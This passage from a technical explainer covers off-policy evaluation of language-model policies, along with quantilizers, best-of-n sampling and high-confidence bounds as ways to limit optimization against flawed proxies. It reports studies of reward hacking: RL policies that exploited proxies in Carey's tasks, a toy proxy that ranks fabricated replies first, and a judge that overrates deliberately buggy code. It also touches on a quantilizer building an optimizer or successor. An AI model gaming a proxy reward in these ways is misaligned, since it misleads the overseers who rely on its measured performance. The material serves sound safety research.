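- a premium policy, the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a "parallel universe" policy, which was the reference model with a prompt about imagining many possible replies and choosing the one that most improves the user's life
- an unhelpful policy with instructions to confuse and mislead the user

None of these came from fine-tuning the reference, so their distances from it may not be typical of a trained successor.

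GPT-5 scored every reply from 0 to 100, and the experiment treated each policy's average score as its true reward. The results therefore measure agreement with GPT-5, which may differ from what users want. GPT-4.1 nano also scored every reply, at about a sixteenth of the cost. Most of the estimators used these cheaper scores after calibration, which converts each one into the GPT-5 score it predicts. The experiment varied the number of prompts and the share of replies with GPT-5 scores, and repeated each combination 50 times.

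| Method | Replies it uses | Pairs of policies in the right order | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalized importance sampling | Old | 38% | 0.160 |
| The same with stabilized weights | Old | 47% | 0.025 |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | Old and new | 78% | 0.046 |
| Judge without calibration | New | 91% | 0.083 |
| Calibrated judge | New | 92% | 0.022 |
| Calibrated judge, adjusted for reply length | New | 94% | 0.026 |
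| Doubly robust, stabilized weights, adjusted for length | Old and new | 94% | 0.026 |

Five policies form ten pairs, and guessing would get half of them right. The unhelpful policy appears in four of the pairs, so a method that identified only that policy and guessed the rest would average 70%. Importance sampling did worse than guessing, probably because every run used the same prompts, so the same few heavily weighted replies caused the same mistakes each time.

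Most of the improvement came from using new replies. Even the uncalibrated judge ordered 91% of pairs correctly, although its 95% confidence intervals never contained the true average. The intervals from importance sampling contained it at least 97% of the time, but their width showed that the estimates were of little use.

### Why a clone kept only 26% of its sample

The clone is a check on the likelihood ratios. It uses the same model and prompt as the old policy, so every ratio should be exactly 1 and the effective sample size should be 100% of the records. The measured effective sample size was 26%, or about 1,300 records.

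To get the ratios, Landesberg and Narayan sent each recorded reply back to the company hosting the models and added up the log-probabilities it returned for the tokens. They suspect that mismatched tokenization, variation between calls to the service, and rounding errors that accumulate over a long reply made these sums inaccurate.

These errors can be small. If the error in the log ratio is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the effective sample size is a fraction e^(−s²) of the number of records, so 26% corresponds to an s of 1.16 nats. An independent error of about 7% in each token's probability would produce that s over a 300-token reply. The measured weights had a heavier tail than normal errors would produce, so a few badly mismatched replies may account for much of the loss.

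Developers who run their own models can avoid some of these problems, but their training and generation software can still round numbers differently. Testing a clone is an easy way to find out how much this matters. At the time of the study, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not let outsiders compute the probability of a given reply under their chat models, so outside evaluators could not use likelihood ratios for those models.

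### Why raising the effective sample size did not help

For the other three policies, the raw effective sample size was below 1%, or 20 to 35 records. Landesberg and Narayan tried to repair the weights by making them depend only on the judge's score. Their method fits one curve that rises with the score and one that falls. It then mixes these curves with a constant weight of 1, in the proportions that give the estimate the lowest variance.

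| Policy | Effective sample size, raw | After stabilizing | Coverage of typical replies | Minimum inflation of the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9× |
| Parallel universe | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5× |
| Premium | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8× |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6× |

The effective sample size rose above 80%, but the method almost guarantees a high value. By default it caps the variance of the weights at 1, which alone keeps the effective sample size at 50% or more, however different the two policies are.

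When the weights are nearly equal, the estimate is close to the reference's average, whichever policy the weights are meant to represent. The raw weights imply a chi-squared divergence above 140 for each of these three policies, but the stabilized weights imply one below 0.25. By the finite-variance bound, the stabilized weights for the unhelpful policy can move the estimate away from that average by at most 0.43 standard deviations of the scores, so the method could do little to reveal how bad the policy was.

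This also explains how the stabilized estimates could have a typical error of only 0.025 and still rank policies no better than chance. The error figures exclude the unhelpful policy, and the other policies' true averages were all close to the reference's, so an estimator that returned the reference's average for every policy would also have had a small error.

### The coverage bound and the 0.70 threshold

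Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower bound on the standard error. Let T be a set of outputs typical of the new policy, with probability α under the new policy and β under the reference. Then

standard error ≥ (σα/√(βn)) · √(1 + χ²_T)

where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the reward for any fixed prompt and reply in T, and χ²_T is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies within T.

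Reweighting multiplies the noise in each outcome by the likelihood ratio w, so the variance of one weighted outcome is at least σ² times the part of E_π₀[w²] that comes from T. If the ratio were constant on T, it would equal α/β, and that part would be β(α/β)² = α²/β. Variation in the ratio within T multiplies this by 1 + χ²_T. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the bound.

To measure coverage, they compute the average log-probability per token that the new policy gives to each reply. T is the set of replies whose average is above a cut-off, chosen so that 90% of the new policy's own replies pass, which makes α 0.9. The coverage β is the share of the old policy's replies that pass. They measured a β of 80%, whereas a perfect clone of the old policy would have a β of 90%.

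They advise against relying on old replies when coverage is below 0.70. This threshold is not a general constant, because they set it for about 5,000 records and a smallest difference of interest of about 0.02. No policy in the benchmark had coverage between 0.49 and 0.80, so any threshold in that range would have sorted the policies the same way. The bound doesn't give a reason to choose 0.70 either. Its coverage term, α/√β, is 1.08 at the threshold and 0.95 for a perfect clone.

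Coverage also explains less of the failure than one would expect from the threshold. The term α/√β is only 1.3 for the parallel-universe policy, 1.8 for the unhelpful one and 2.1 for the premium one, so most of the inflation in the table must come from the mismatch inside T. The parallel-universe policy has the best coverage of the three but the largest inflation. A policy could pass the 0.70 check and still be impossible to evaluate from old records.

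If the noise in each score were 0.1, the standard errors for these three policies would be at least 0.034 to 0.086, based on their inflation factors. But reliably detecting a difference of 0.02 requires a standard error of about 0.005.

The bound gives no minimum error when the reward has no noise, as with a judge that always gives the same reply the same score, although the estimate still varies because the replies vary. The bound also assumes true likelihood ratios, so it does not apply to the stabilized weights, which can have low variance and mainly suffer from bias.

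### A simulation with exact likelihood ratios

The experiment cannot separate the effects of poor coverage from those of errors in the ratios, so Landesberg and Narayan also ran a simulation in which the ratios were exact. Each policy drew tokens independently from a vocabulary of 1,000. For medium and large shifts between policies, coverage fell from above 0.8 at 25 tokens to below 0.01 at 400. Importance sampling's error grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5, while the error from scoring new outputs stayed near 0.01.

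The reward in this simulation depended only on the first token, so weighting by that token's ratio alone would also have been unbiased, without the noise from the other 399 ratios. Evaluators can use this shortcut when they know which choices affect the outcome, but in an ordinary reply any token might matter.

Landesberg and Narayan conclude that at 0.03 nats per token, coverage is almost zero for replies of ordinary length. This agrees with the exp(KL) theorem. At that rate, a reply reaches 8.5 nats, the log of 4,961, after about 280 tokens.

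### What scoring new replies assumes

The best method in the benchmark generates new replies, has the cheap judge score them, and converts the scores using a curve that never falls as the judge's score rises. Including reply length in the conversion helped because judges tend to give long replies higher scores. Using every prompt, but GPT-5 scores for only 5% of replies, the method ordered 99% of pairs correctly. Scoring every reply with GPT-5 would have cost 14 times as much.

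This method requires the judge's errors to average zero on the new policy's replies after calibration on the reference's replies, but it doesn't require the old replies to cover the new ones. The errors did average zero for the clone, the premium policy and the parallel-universe policy. For the unhelpful policy, the calibrated judge overestimated the average score by 0.31. This error didn't change the ranking because the policy was still clearly the worst.

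In a second experiment, on programming problems, unit tests supplied the true reward and GPT-4o mini was the judge. It overestimated the pass rate of its own programs by 0.065, and that of a policy that wrote deliberately buggy code by 0.28. In both experiments, the proxy was accurate for the reference and inaccurate for another policy.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking for this with 50 to 200 expensive labels on each new policy's replies. A check of that size would easily catch an average error of 0.31, but it would probably miss a rare failure. A failure that happens once in a thousand replies has an 82% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200.

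### OTROPE: matching replies by meaning

Likelihood ratios treat two replies as unrelated even when they say nearly the same thing in different words. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) instead compares the meaning of replies, using an embedding model that turns each prompt and reply into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The method needs human labels for old replies and unlabelled replies from the new policy, but no likelihoods.

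The estimate has the same form as a doubly robust one. It takes a proxy judge's scores for the new replies and corrects them with the judge's average error on the labelled old replies, giving more weight to old replies that resemble the new ones. The weights come from optimal transport, which finds the way to move one collection of points onto another with the least total distance. Because the old replies can have any weights, in the basic solution each new reply's share of the weight goes to the closest labelled reply. In practice, the method spreads the weight more smoothly to keep the computation stable.

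Xiang and colleagues tested the method on human preference data. In the two Chatbot Arena tests, the old policy was Koala 13B, an early open model, and the true reward was the new model's win rate against four other models. The tests on RewardBench 2, a collection of model replies for testing reward models, used a mixture of old models. Five small language models together acted as the proxy judge. The table gives average errors in the estimated win rate:

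| New policy | True win rate | Importance sampling | Unweighted correction | Doubly robust | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Arena) | 0.755 | 0.414 | 0.086 | 0.088 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (Arena) | 0.607 | 0.272 | 0.075 | 0.065 | 0.010 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (RewardBench 2) | 0.843 | 0.273 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.103 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers (RewardBench 2) | 0.870 | 0.263 | 0.105 | 0.129 | 0.071 |

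OTROPE had the smallest error in every row. It also did better than DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model, used alone as the judge. But the importance-sampling and doubly robust figures use likelihood ratios estimated by a classifier, so they do not show how those methods would perform with exact ratios.

OTROPE replaces coverage of exact replies with two other assumptions. The old replies must cover the same regions of the embedding space as the new ones, and the judge's error must change smoothly within that space. The second assumption is risky when a small edit can make a correct reply wrong. Two medical answers that differ only in the position of a decimal point could have almost identical embeddings, even though one is correct and the other dangerous.

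Xiang and colleagues checked the first assumption by comparing each new reply's distance to the nearest old reply with its distance to the nearest other new reply. The average ratio was 0.98 on the Arena data and between 5.7 and 5.9 on RewardBench 2, where errors were also larger. The ratio was higher on RewardBench 2 mainly because its new replies were much closer to one another. The distances to old replies were similar in the two datasets, at about 0.86 and 0.95.

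The theoretical guarantee is weak. Part of the error bound shrinks as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of labels and d is the number of dimensions in which the replies effectively vary. Xiang and colleagues estimate that d is about 24 for the Arena data, so halving this part of the bound would take about 17 million times as many labels.

The measured errors are far below the guaranteed bound, but they depend on details such as how many dimensions of the embedding are kept. Keeping 64 instead of 128 raised the error for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0.010 to 0.076, almost the same as the unweighted correction's 0.080. A developer who didn't know the true win rate would have had no direct way to tell which setting was more accurate.

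### Simulating an agent's environment

New outputs are harder to score when they come from an agent. Each web page or file the agent sees depends on what it did earlier, so getting new outputs means running the agent, which may cost money and have irreversible side effects. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) propose a system, ADWM, that runs the agent in a simulator trained on recorded episodes.

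At each step of the simulation, the agent reads a compressed version of the current observation and chooses an action as text. A diffusion model then generates the next observation by starting from random noise and removing it in stages, and another network predicts the reward. The estimate is the average total reward over many simulated episodes.

Generating each observation all at once avoids the errors that build up when a simulator writes one token at a time, although errors can still carry over from one step to the next. Liu and colleagues report that ADWM ranked agents correctly on several kinds of multi-turn tasks and outperformed standard estimators.

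ADWM replaces coverage with the assumption that the simulator can predict what happens after actions that the recorded agents rarely or never took. If no recorded agent deleted a database, the records contain no evidence of what would follow, but the simulator will still generate an observation and a reward.

A second problem comes from how ADWM adapts the simulator to the new agent. In a real environment, the next observation depends on the history and the latest action, not on the agent's future choices. ADWM nevertheless favours observations that lead to futures in which the new agent would probably take the recorded actions. The full importance-sampling formula would cancel this adjustment by dividing by the old agents' probabilities, but ADWM omits the division because those probabilities are unknown.

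For example, suppose an action leads to page A or page B with equal probability, and the agent then has one choice left. On page A, the old and new agents always make the same choice. On page B, the old agents split evenly between two links and the new agent always clicks the first. The formula gives page A a factor of 1 and page B a factor of ½, so at full strength the adjustment would make the simulator show page A two thirds of the time. The simulator would then under-represent the situations where the agents differ, which are the most important ones to evaluate. Setting one parameter to zero turns the adjustment off.

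### Clinical treatment and health coaching

Suppose a hospital wants to use old patient records to evaluate a learned policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, the policy recommends a dose, and doctors chose the same dose 60% of the time. A three-day stay involves 18 decisions. A record counts only if the doctor matched the policy every time, which happens with probability 0.6^18, or about one in 10,000.

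The policy is then a filtered reference, and ten thousand patient records would contain about one usable case. If stays vary in length, most of the usable records will come from the shortest stays, since a stay with three decisions has a 22% chance of matching. The weights also depend on why doctors chose each dose. If doctors responded to something the records omit, such as how frail a patient looked, the estimate could be wrong even with many matching records.

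The distance was much smaller in a pilot study of an online health coach built on a language model. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) collected 350 conversation turns from seven students, who rated 280 of them. The researchers compared rules for choosing which of three tools to use, if any, and whether to answer briefly or in detail, rather than comparing complete replies. This left only eight possible actions per turn.

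The likelihood ratios stayed small because there were so few actions. The researchers capped the ratios at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them, or about one turn. In turns 5 to 10 of a conversation, for example, the coach used a tool 70% of the time, so a rule that always used one and didn't change the style would have a typical ratio of about 1.4. In later turns, where tool use fell to 26%, the ratio would be about 3.8.

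The results were imprecise even though the ratios were small. On a combined reward, always using a tool scored 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524) and never using one scored 0.044 (95% interval −0.045 to 0.198), so the intervals overlap. When Ozolcer and Bae reported user satisfaction and the objective measures separately, never using a tool did slightly better on both. The ranking reversed because the combined score uses different weights for users with high and low health literacy.

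The researchers also estimated that always using tools would greatly reduce satisfaction among users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. The seven people were divided into four groups, so one person's habits could have produced this result. The coach's decision probabilities were unknown, so the researchers had to estimate them from the same small dataset.

The evaluation treated each turn separately, which ignores how one reply affects the rest of the conversation. Evaluating whole conversations would require multiplying the ratios from all the turns. The sessions averaged about 15 turns, and at that length a ratio of 2 on every turn would give a weight of about 33,000.

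Nobody ran the alternative coaching rules with users, so the true errors of these estimates are unknown, as they are in most applications. Chatbot Arena replies are useful for research because people or stronger models can score them later, but nobody can observe how a past patient would have responded to a different dose.

### How the failures compare with the theoretical limits

The language-model experiments don't report exact divergences, so they can't test the sample-size theorems directly. A simulation by Xiang and colleagues comes closer because its distributions are known. Each output has five normally distributed coordinates with a standard deviation of 0.5 and some truncation at the extremes. The new policy shifts the outputs by a distance τ in the direction that affects the reward, which gives a KL divergence of about 2τ². With 1,000 labelled records, the exp(KL) limit is ln 1,000,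 or about 6.9 nats.

| Shift τ | KL, in nats | exp(KL) | True average reward | Average error, importance sampling | Average error, OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 3,000 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 18 | 66 million | 8.0 | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 32 | 79 trillion | 9.9 | 9.9 | 4.6 |

Importance sampling failed where the theorem predicts. At 2 nats, its average error was 23% of the true value, even though 1,000 records is far more than exp(KL). This error came from variance, since the effective sample size at this distance is only about 18. At 8 nats, just past the limit, the error was larger than the true value. At 32 nats, nearly every estimate was close to zero because the records contained almost nothing that the new policy would produce.

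OTROPE's errors grew more slowly, but they still reached almost half of the true value at 32 nats. Its embedding kept only the prompt and the direction that affected the reward, and an evaluator of real replies would not know that direction in advance. Even with this advantage, OTROPE could only match new outputs to the nearest old ones, which had much lower rewards when the shift was large.

The Arena results fit the same pattern. The premium policy's likelihood ratios spanned about 130 orders of magnitude, or 300 nats, compared with a theoretical limit of 8.5 nats. That range includes extreme replies and measurement errors, so it is not an estimate of the KL divergence. Still, the gap is probably too large to close with a realistic increase in the number of records.

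## Limiting the likelihood ratio directly, and setting the limit from data

Reweighting failed in those tests because the new policies, which were not built to stay close to the old one, had enormous likelihood ratios. A developer can instead choose a cap on the ratio and build a policy that stays within it. The cap can come from a worst-case argument or from the reference policy's recorded losses.

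### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the simplest such policy, the quantilizer, in 2015. It ranks the reference's outputs by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q of the reference's probability, and draws at random from what it kept. The quantilizer is identical to the reference at q = 1, and as q shrinks it approaches an optimizer that always picks the highest-scoring output the reference can produce. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of the proposal, suggests a reference that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it.

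For the toy replies of the first section, the quantilizer gives:

| Fraction q | Vague | Correct | Fabricated | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 0 |

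At q = 0.1, true reward is 0.90, while a KL penalty cannot raise it above 0.32 at any β. Below that fraction, true reward falls to zero while the proxy keeps rising. Lowering q therefore seems to improve performance until the policy fails, possibly with no sign beforehand. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) warn of this pattern in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents.

The guarantee concerns hidden loss, meaning any harm that the proxy leaves out. Every output that the quantilizer keeps has a likelihood ratio of 1/q, except that an output on the boundary may keep only part of its probability. So the ratio-cap bound of the second section applies with M = 1/q, and for any nonnegative loss ℓ,

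E_π[ℓ] ≤ (1/q) · E_π₀[ℓ]

A 0.01-quantilizer's expected loss is at most 100 times the reference's, whatever the loss is. The fabrication rate in the table reaches this limit in every row because the proxy ranks fabrications first.

To see how a developer might choose q, suppose that the reference's proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that true reward is the proxy minus a hidden loss that averages 0.005. The top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, so true reward is at least

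1 − q/2 − 0.005/q

This guarantee peaks at 0.90, when q = 0.1. Copying the reference earns 0.495. A 0.01-quantilizer has the same guarantee, because its higher scores no longer make up for the hidden loss it might cause, and at q = 0.005 the guarantee is slightly below zero. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simpler rule, which is to divide the reference's average error by the largest average error one would accept. With a largest acceptable average error of 0.05, this rule also gives q = 0.1.

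### The optimality theorem

Taylor also proved that no other policy does better under the same guarantee. If a policy's expected loss must be at most 1/q times the reference's for every nonnegative loss function, then this must hold for a loss function that is zero except on a single output. For that function, the policy's expected loss divided by the reference's equals the output's likelihood ratio, so no output's likelihood ratio can exceed 1/q.

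Among the policies that obey the cap, the quantilizer has the highest proxy reward. It gives the output with the highest proxy reward as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

The theorem compares policies by their worst case over all losses. A developer who knew that the dangerous outputs were all of one kind could do better by excluding those outputs.

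### Best-of-n sampling

Running a quantilizer exactly requires knowing the score that marks the top fraction q. Best-of-n sampling avoids this by drawing n outputs from the reference and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. It can return an output y only if at least one draw produced y, which happens with probability at most nπ₀(y), so no likelihood ratio exceeds n.

If no two outputs have the same score and each is individually rare, the divergences have simple formulas. Let u be the share of the reference's outputs that score below a given output. Under the reference, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u with probability uⁿ, so the likelihood ratio is

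w = n uⁿ⁻¹

For the KL divergence, average ln w over the best-of-n policy's outputs. The average of ln u there is −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Averaging w² over the reference gives

1 + χ² = n²/(2n − 1)

With n = 16, KL is 1.84 nats and one plus chi-squared is 8.26. Mroueh gives the formula for the other Rényi orders:

D_α = 1/(α − 1) · ln( n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1) )

As α grows, this approaches ln n, or 2.77 nats for n = 16.

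| | Best of 16 | Quantilizer, q = 1/16 | Quantilizer, q = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest likelihood ratio | 16 | 16 | 6.3 |
| KL, in nats | 1.84 | 2.77 | 1.84 |
| One plus chi-squared | 8.26 | 16 | 6.3 |
| Average percentile of proxy score | 94.1 | 96.9 | 92.0 |

The quantilizer scores higher than best-of-16 when both have the same ratio cap, as the optimality theorem requires. Best-of-16 scores higher when they have the same KL, but it could make a rare failure 16 times as common, compared with 6.3 times for the quantilizer. If the reference fails once in 10,000 outputs and that failure gets the highest proxy score, best-of-16 fails 0.16% of the time. The cap on loss also grows with n, the number of samples best-of-n chooses from. In earlier experiments that Mroueh cites, true reward eventually fell under heavier optimization.

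Drawing 160 outputs and picking at random from the best ten gets closer to the quantilizer without finding its threshold. This keeps the cap at exactly 16 and raises the average percentile to 96.6, but it takes ten times as many draws.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which researchers long treated as exact, is in general only an upper limit. Let F(y) be the probability that a reference output scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same score, best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ. For the toy replies, best-of-16 gives 18.5% vague, 66.6% correct and 14.9% fabricated. Its KL is 1.44 nats, well below the formula's 1.84.

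The gap can be much larger. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, the reference has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The policy can at most pick the good one every time, so KL never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as the number of draws increases. They also prove that the formula is off by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where n is the number of draws and δ is the probability of the reference's most likely output. With 16 draws of long replies, where every possible reply has a probability below one in a million, the error is under 0.0005 nats. The formula can be badly wrong for short answers to a multiple-choice question.

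### An optimizer with only a few bits

One objection to quantilizers is that they are equivalent to an optimizer whose output is only a few bits long, which could still be dangerous. A numbered list of pseudorandom draws from the reference will almost certainly include one from the top fraction q if the list is a few times 1/q long. An optimizer can name that draw with about log₂(1/q) bits, plus a few more, and so match an output that the quantilizer might have chosen. Conversely, if the reference picks random computer programs and gives an n-bit program a probability of around 2⁻ⁿ, a quantilizer with a q of about that size scores at least as well as the best n-bit program.

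Both halves of the argument are about proxy scores, but the quantilizer's guarantee is about hidden loss. An optimizer that uses four bits to choose among 16 fresh draws from the reference is doing best-of-16 sampling, so its expected loss is at most 16 times the reference's, but this limit doesn't apply if it chooses among 16 arbitrary programs. The second half also requires a reference that gives short, high-scoring programs substantial probability. The Bayesian imitator in Cohen and colleagues' theorem does this, but human behaviour may not.

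### When imitating or optimizing has a better guarantee

The 1/q bound requires a nonnegative loss, so the proxy must not underestimate true reward. *How Useful Is Quantilization For Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when the proxy can underestimate it. Let h be the hidden reward, meaning true reward minus the proxy, and suppose its average under the reference is at least −k. The best policy then depends on what else is known about h.

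If h never exceeds some c, then c − h is a nonnegative loss that averages at most c + k under the reference. The 1/q bound limits it to (c + k)/q under the quantilizer, so

E_π[h] ≥ −k/q − c(1 − q)/q

The last term is needed because the hidden benefits of some ordinary outputs may offset the hidden harms of others, and the quantilizer might keep only the harmful outputs. MIRI lists this among the method's weaknesses. In the earlier example, with k = 0.005, allowing hidden benefits of up to c = 0.1 moves the best q from 0.1 to 0.46 and lowers the guarantee from 0.90 to 0.64. Once c reaches 0.5, copying the reference gives the best guarantee.

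Now suppose that h is never below −c but has no upper limit. Always choosing the highest-scoring output guarantees the maximum proxy reward minus c, and copying the reference guarantees its average proxy reward minus k. Carey proves that no policy has a better guarantee than the larger of these two, so there is no reason to quantilize. (The published theorem bounds every policy's guarantee by each of the two, but the proof supports only the larger bound.) In the example, optimizing guarantees 1 − c and copying guarantees 0.495, so optimizing has the better guarantee if c is below about 0.5.

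If h has no limit in either direction, only a policy identical to the reference has any guarantee. For any other policy, some hidden reward function assigns arbitrarily large harms to outputs that the policy produces more often than the reference does, and equally large benefits to outputs that it produces less often.

Carey also criticizes methods that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to the demonstrations. When there are many possible actions, the chosen one may have almost no probability under the reference, and so a very large likelihood ratio. The criticism does not apply to the randomized policy that is optimal under a KL penalty, because its likelihood ratios are bounded when the proxy reward is bounded.

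### Finding a reference to trust

Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how to estimate its average error. The usual suggestion is human behaviour, but a quantilizer samples from a model of human behaviour, so it inherits the imitation errors described in the fifth section. If the model takes an action one time in a thousand, a 0.001-quantilizer could take that action every time, no matter how rarely people take it.

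If an audit of 10,000 outputs from the reference policy finds no failures, then with 95% confidence its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, and a 0.01-quantilizer's failure rate is below about 3%.

MIRI also notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated decisions. If an agent quantilizes each of 20 decisions with q = ½, its likelihood ratio is capped at 2 for each decision but at 2²⁰, about a million, for the whole sequence. The total expected loss is still at most twice the reference's if it is the sum of the losses from each decision and no decision affects the others. But if one particular sequence of choices causes the harm, the expected loss can be about a million times the reference's. Quantilizing the whole plan once avoids multiplying the caps, but the agent then has to rank complete plans.

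The agent might also build an ordinary optimizer to do its work. MIRI responds that a quantilizer will rarely do this if the reference policy rarely does. If people would do it once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does it at most once in 10,000. Demski and Garrabrant point out that nothing in particular makes a quantilizer preserve its method when it improves itself or builds a successor. Both claims can be true, because an event that is unlikely in any one decision can become likely over enough decisions.

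### Carey's experiments in 2019

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks whose proxies were easy to exploit. In a driving task, the proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right instead of for finishing quickly. In a hopping task, the proxy rewarded a robot for leaning forward. In a pinball game, the proxy was the ordinary score, and the true reward was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely.

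Carey used 901 human demonstrations for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball, and trained each quantilizer to imitate only those with the highest proxy scores. Carey then compared each quantilizer with a policy that imitated all the demonstrations and with a policy trained on the proxy by reinforcement learning.

The optimized policies exploited the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers had higher true reward. The 0.01-quantilizer was substantially better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theory's guarantee applied only to pinball, because hidden reward is never positive in that task.

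The policies were not exact quantilizers. A network that imitates the best demonstrations can still produce actions outside them, so its likelihood ratios could exceed 1/q. The networks also learned from very little data, since the top 1% of the hopping demonstrations contained only 38 episodes.

### A lower confidence bound from old records

A quantilizer's cap guards against every possible loss, including ones the trained policy would never cause. Recorded outcomes can show that a particular policy is better than its worst case. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a method for computing a lower limit on a new policy's true reward from such records, at a chosen confidence level.

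Each record is a whole episode, with its total reward scaled between 0 and 1. Importance sampling turns that reward into a weighted return X whose average is J. The difficulty is that X has a huge range. In a 20-step version of the driving task, the largest possible weighted return was about 2.5 billion, but the largest among 100,000 recorded episodes was 316.

The method replaces every X above a threshold c with c. This can only lower the average, so a lower limit on the new average is also a lower limit on J. Let Y be the capped return and V its sample variance. With probability at least 1 − δ,

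J ≥ average of Y − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

A high threshold makes the last term large, and a low one discards too much reward. The threshold must not depend on the records that enter the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose it with a twentieth of the data and compute the bound from the rest. In the driving task, the best threshold was about 100. The average weighted return was 0.191, and the methods gave these limits:

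| Method | 95% lower limit on true reward |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality, using only the range | −5,831,000 |
| Bernstein's inequality with the sample variance, no threshold | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality, using the largest observed return | 0.055 |
| Bernstein's inequality with the threshold | 0.154 |

The lower limit still holds when the new policy takes actions the old one never took, because leaving out those actions' rewards can only make the estimate too low.

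Thomas and colleagues also tried the method on a simulator of online advertising, which they fitted to data from a large company's website. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per 20-step episode and the new one about 0.086, an improvement of 12%. With two million episodes, the 95% lower limit was 0.077, just enough to show that the new policy was better. Three million more episodes raised the limit to 0.0803, a certified improvement of 5% over the old policy. The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could collect that much data in weeks, but few other applications could.

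### Testing many candidates on the same records

The confidence level applies to a policy chosen before anyone looks at the data. If a developer tests twenty bad policies and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Searching for the policy with the best estimate makes this worse, because it tends to select policies whose estimates are too high.

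Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, solve this by splitting the records. Their algorithm searches for one candidate policy using a fifth of the episodes, then tests it once on the rest. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns no policy. To keep the search from overfitting, the algorithm can consider only mixtures that follow the candidate with probability α at each step and the old policy otherwise. Such a mixture limits how much probability can shift between actions, but not the likelihood ratio. With α = 0.1, an action's probability can rise from 0.0001 to 0.1, a ratio of about 1,000.

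In their version of the driving task, the search found an improvement under the guaranteed bound with 900 episodes, or 400 when it used mixtures. An approximate bound, computed by resampling the data, needed as few as 50 episodes across their tasks. This bound has no strict guarantee, but every method, including this one, approved a worse policy less than 0.6% of the time in the driving task, far below the allowed 5%, and never in the other two tasks.

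The chance of approving at least one bad policy can grow if a developer repeats the procedure. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the upper limit on this chance over k rounds from 2δ to kδ, where δ is the limit for one round. With δ at 5%, the chance over ten rounds could therefore be up to 50%.

### Conformal policy control

Thomas and colleagues' test gives a verdict on a finished policy. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead use the records to decide how much of a trained policy's behaviour to allow. The user states a tolerance for expected loss, such as 4% of outputs being fabricated, and the method looks for a cap that meets it:

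1. Start with a reference whose expected loss is within the tolerance, and record the loss of each of its outputs on a scale from 0 to B. Train a new policy by any method.
2. For each possible cap M, define a restricted policy whose probabilities are proportional to min(π(y), M π₀(y)). A small enough M gives back the reference, and a large one gives the trained policy.
3. Reweight the records to represent the restricted policy. Add one imaginary record for the next output, with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss B. The weighted average of all these losses is the calibrated risk.
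4. Begin with the smallest M and increase it until the calibrated risk exceeds the tolerance. Use the last value that passed.
5. At deployment, draw an output from the trained policy and accept it with probability min(1, M π₀(y)/π(y)). If it fails, draw again. The accepted outputs follow the restricted policy exactly.

Here is the calculation for the toy policies, with a loss of 1 for a fabrication and a thousand reference records that contain exactly ten:

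| Cap M | Fabricated | True reward | Largest actual ratio | Draws accepted | Calibrated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.09 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.15 | 1.7 | 60% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 0.26 | 2.9 | 70% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 0.35 | 5.9 | 85% | 6.4% |
| 20 | 20% | 0.30 | 20 | 100% | 21.6% |

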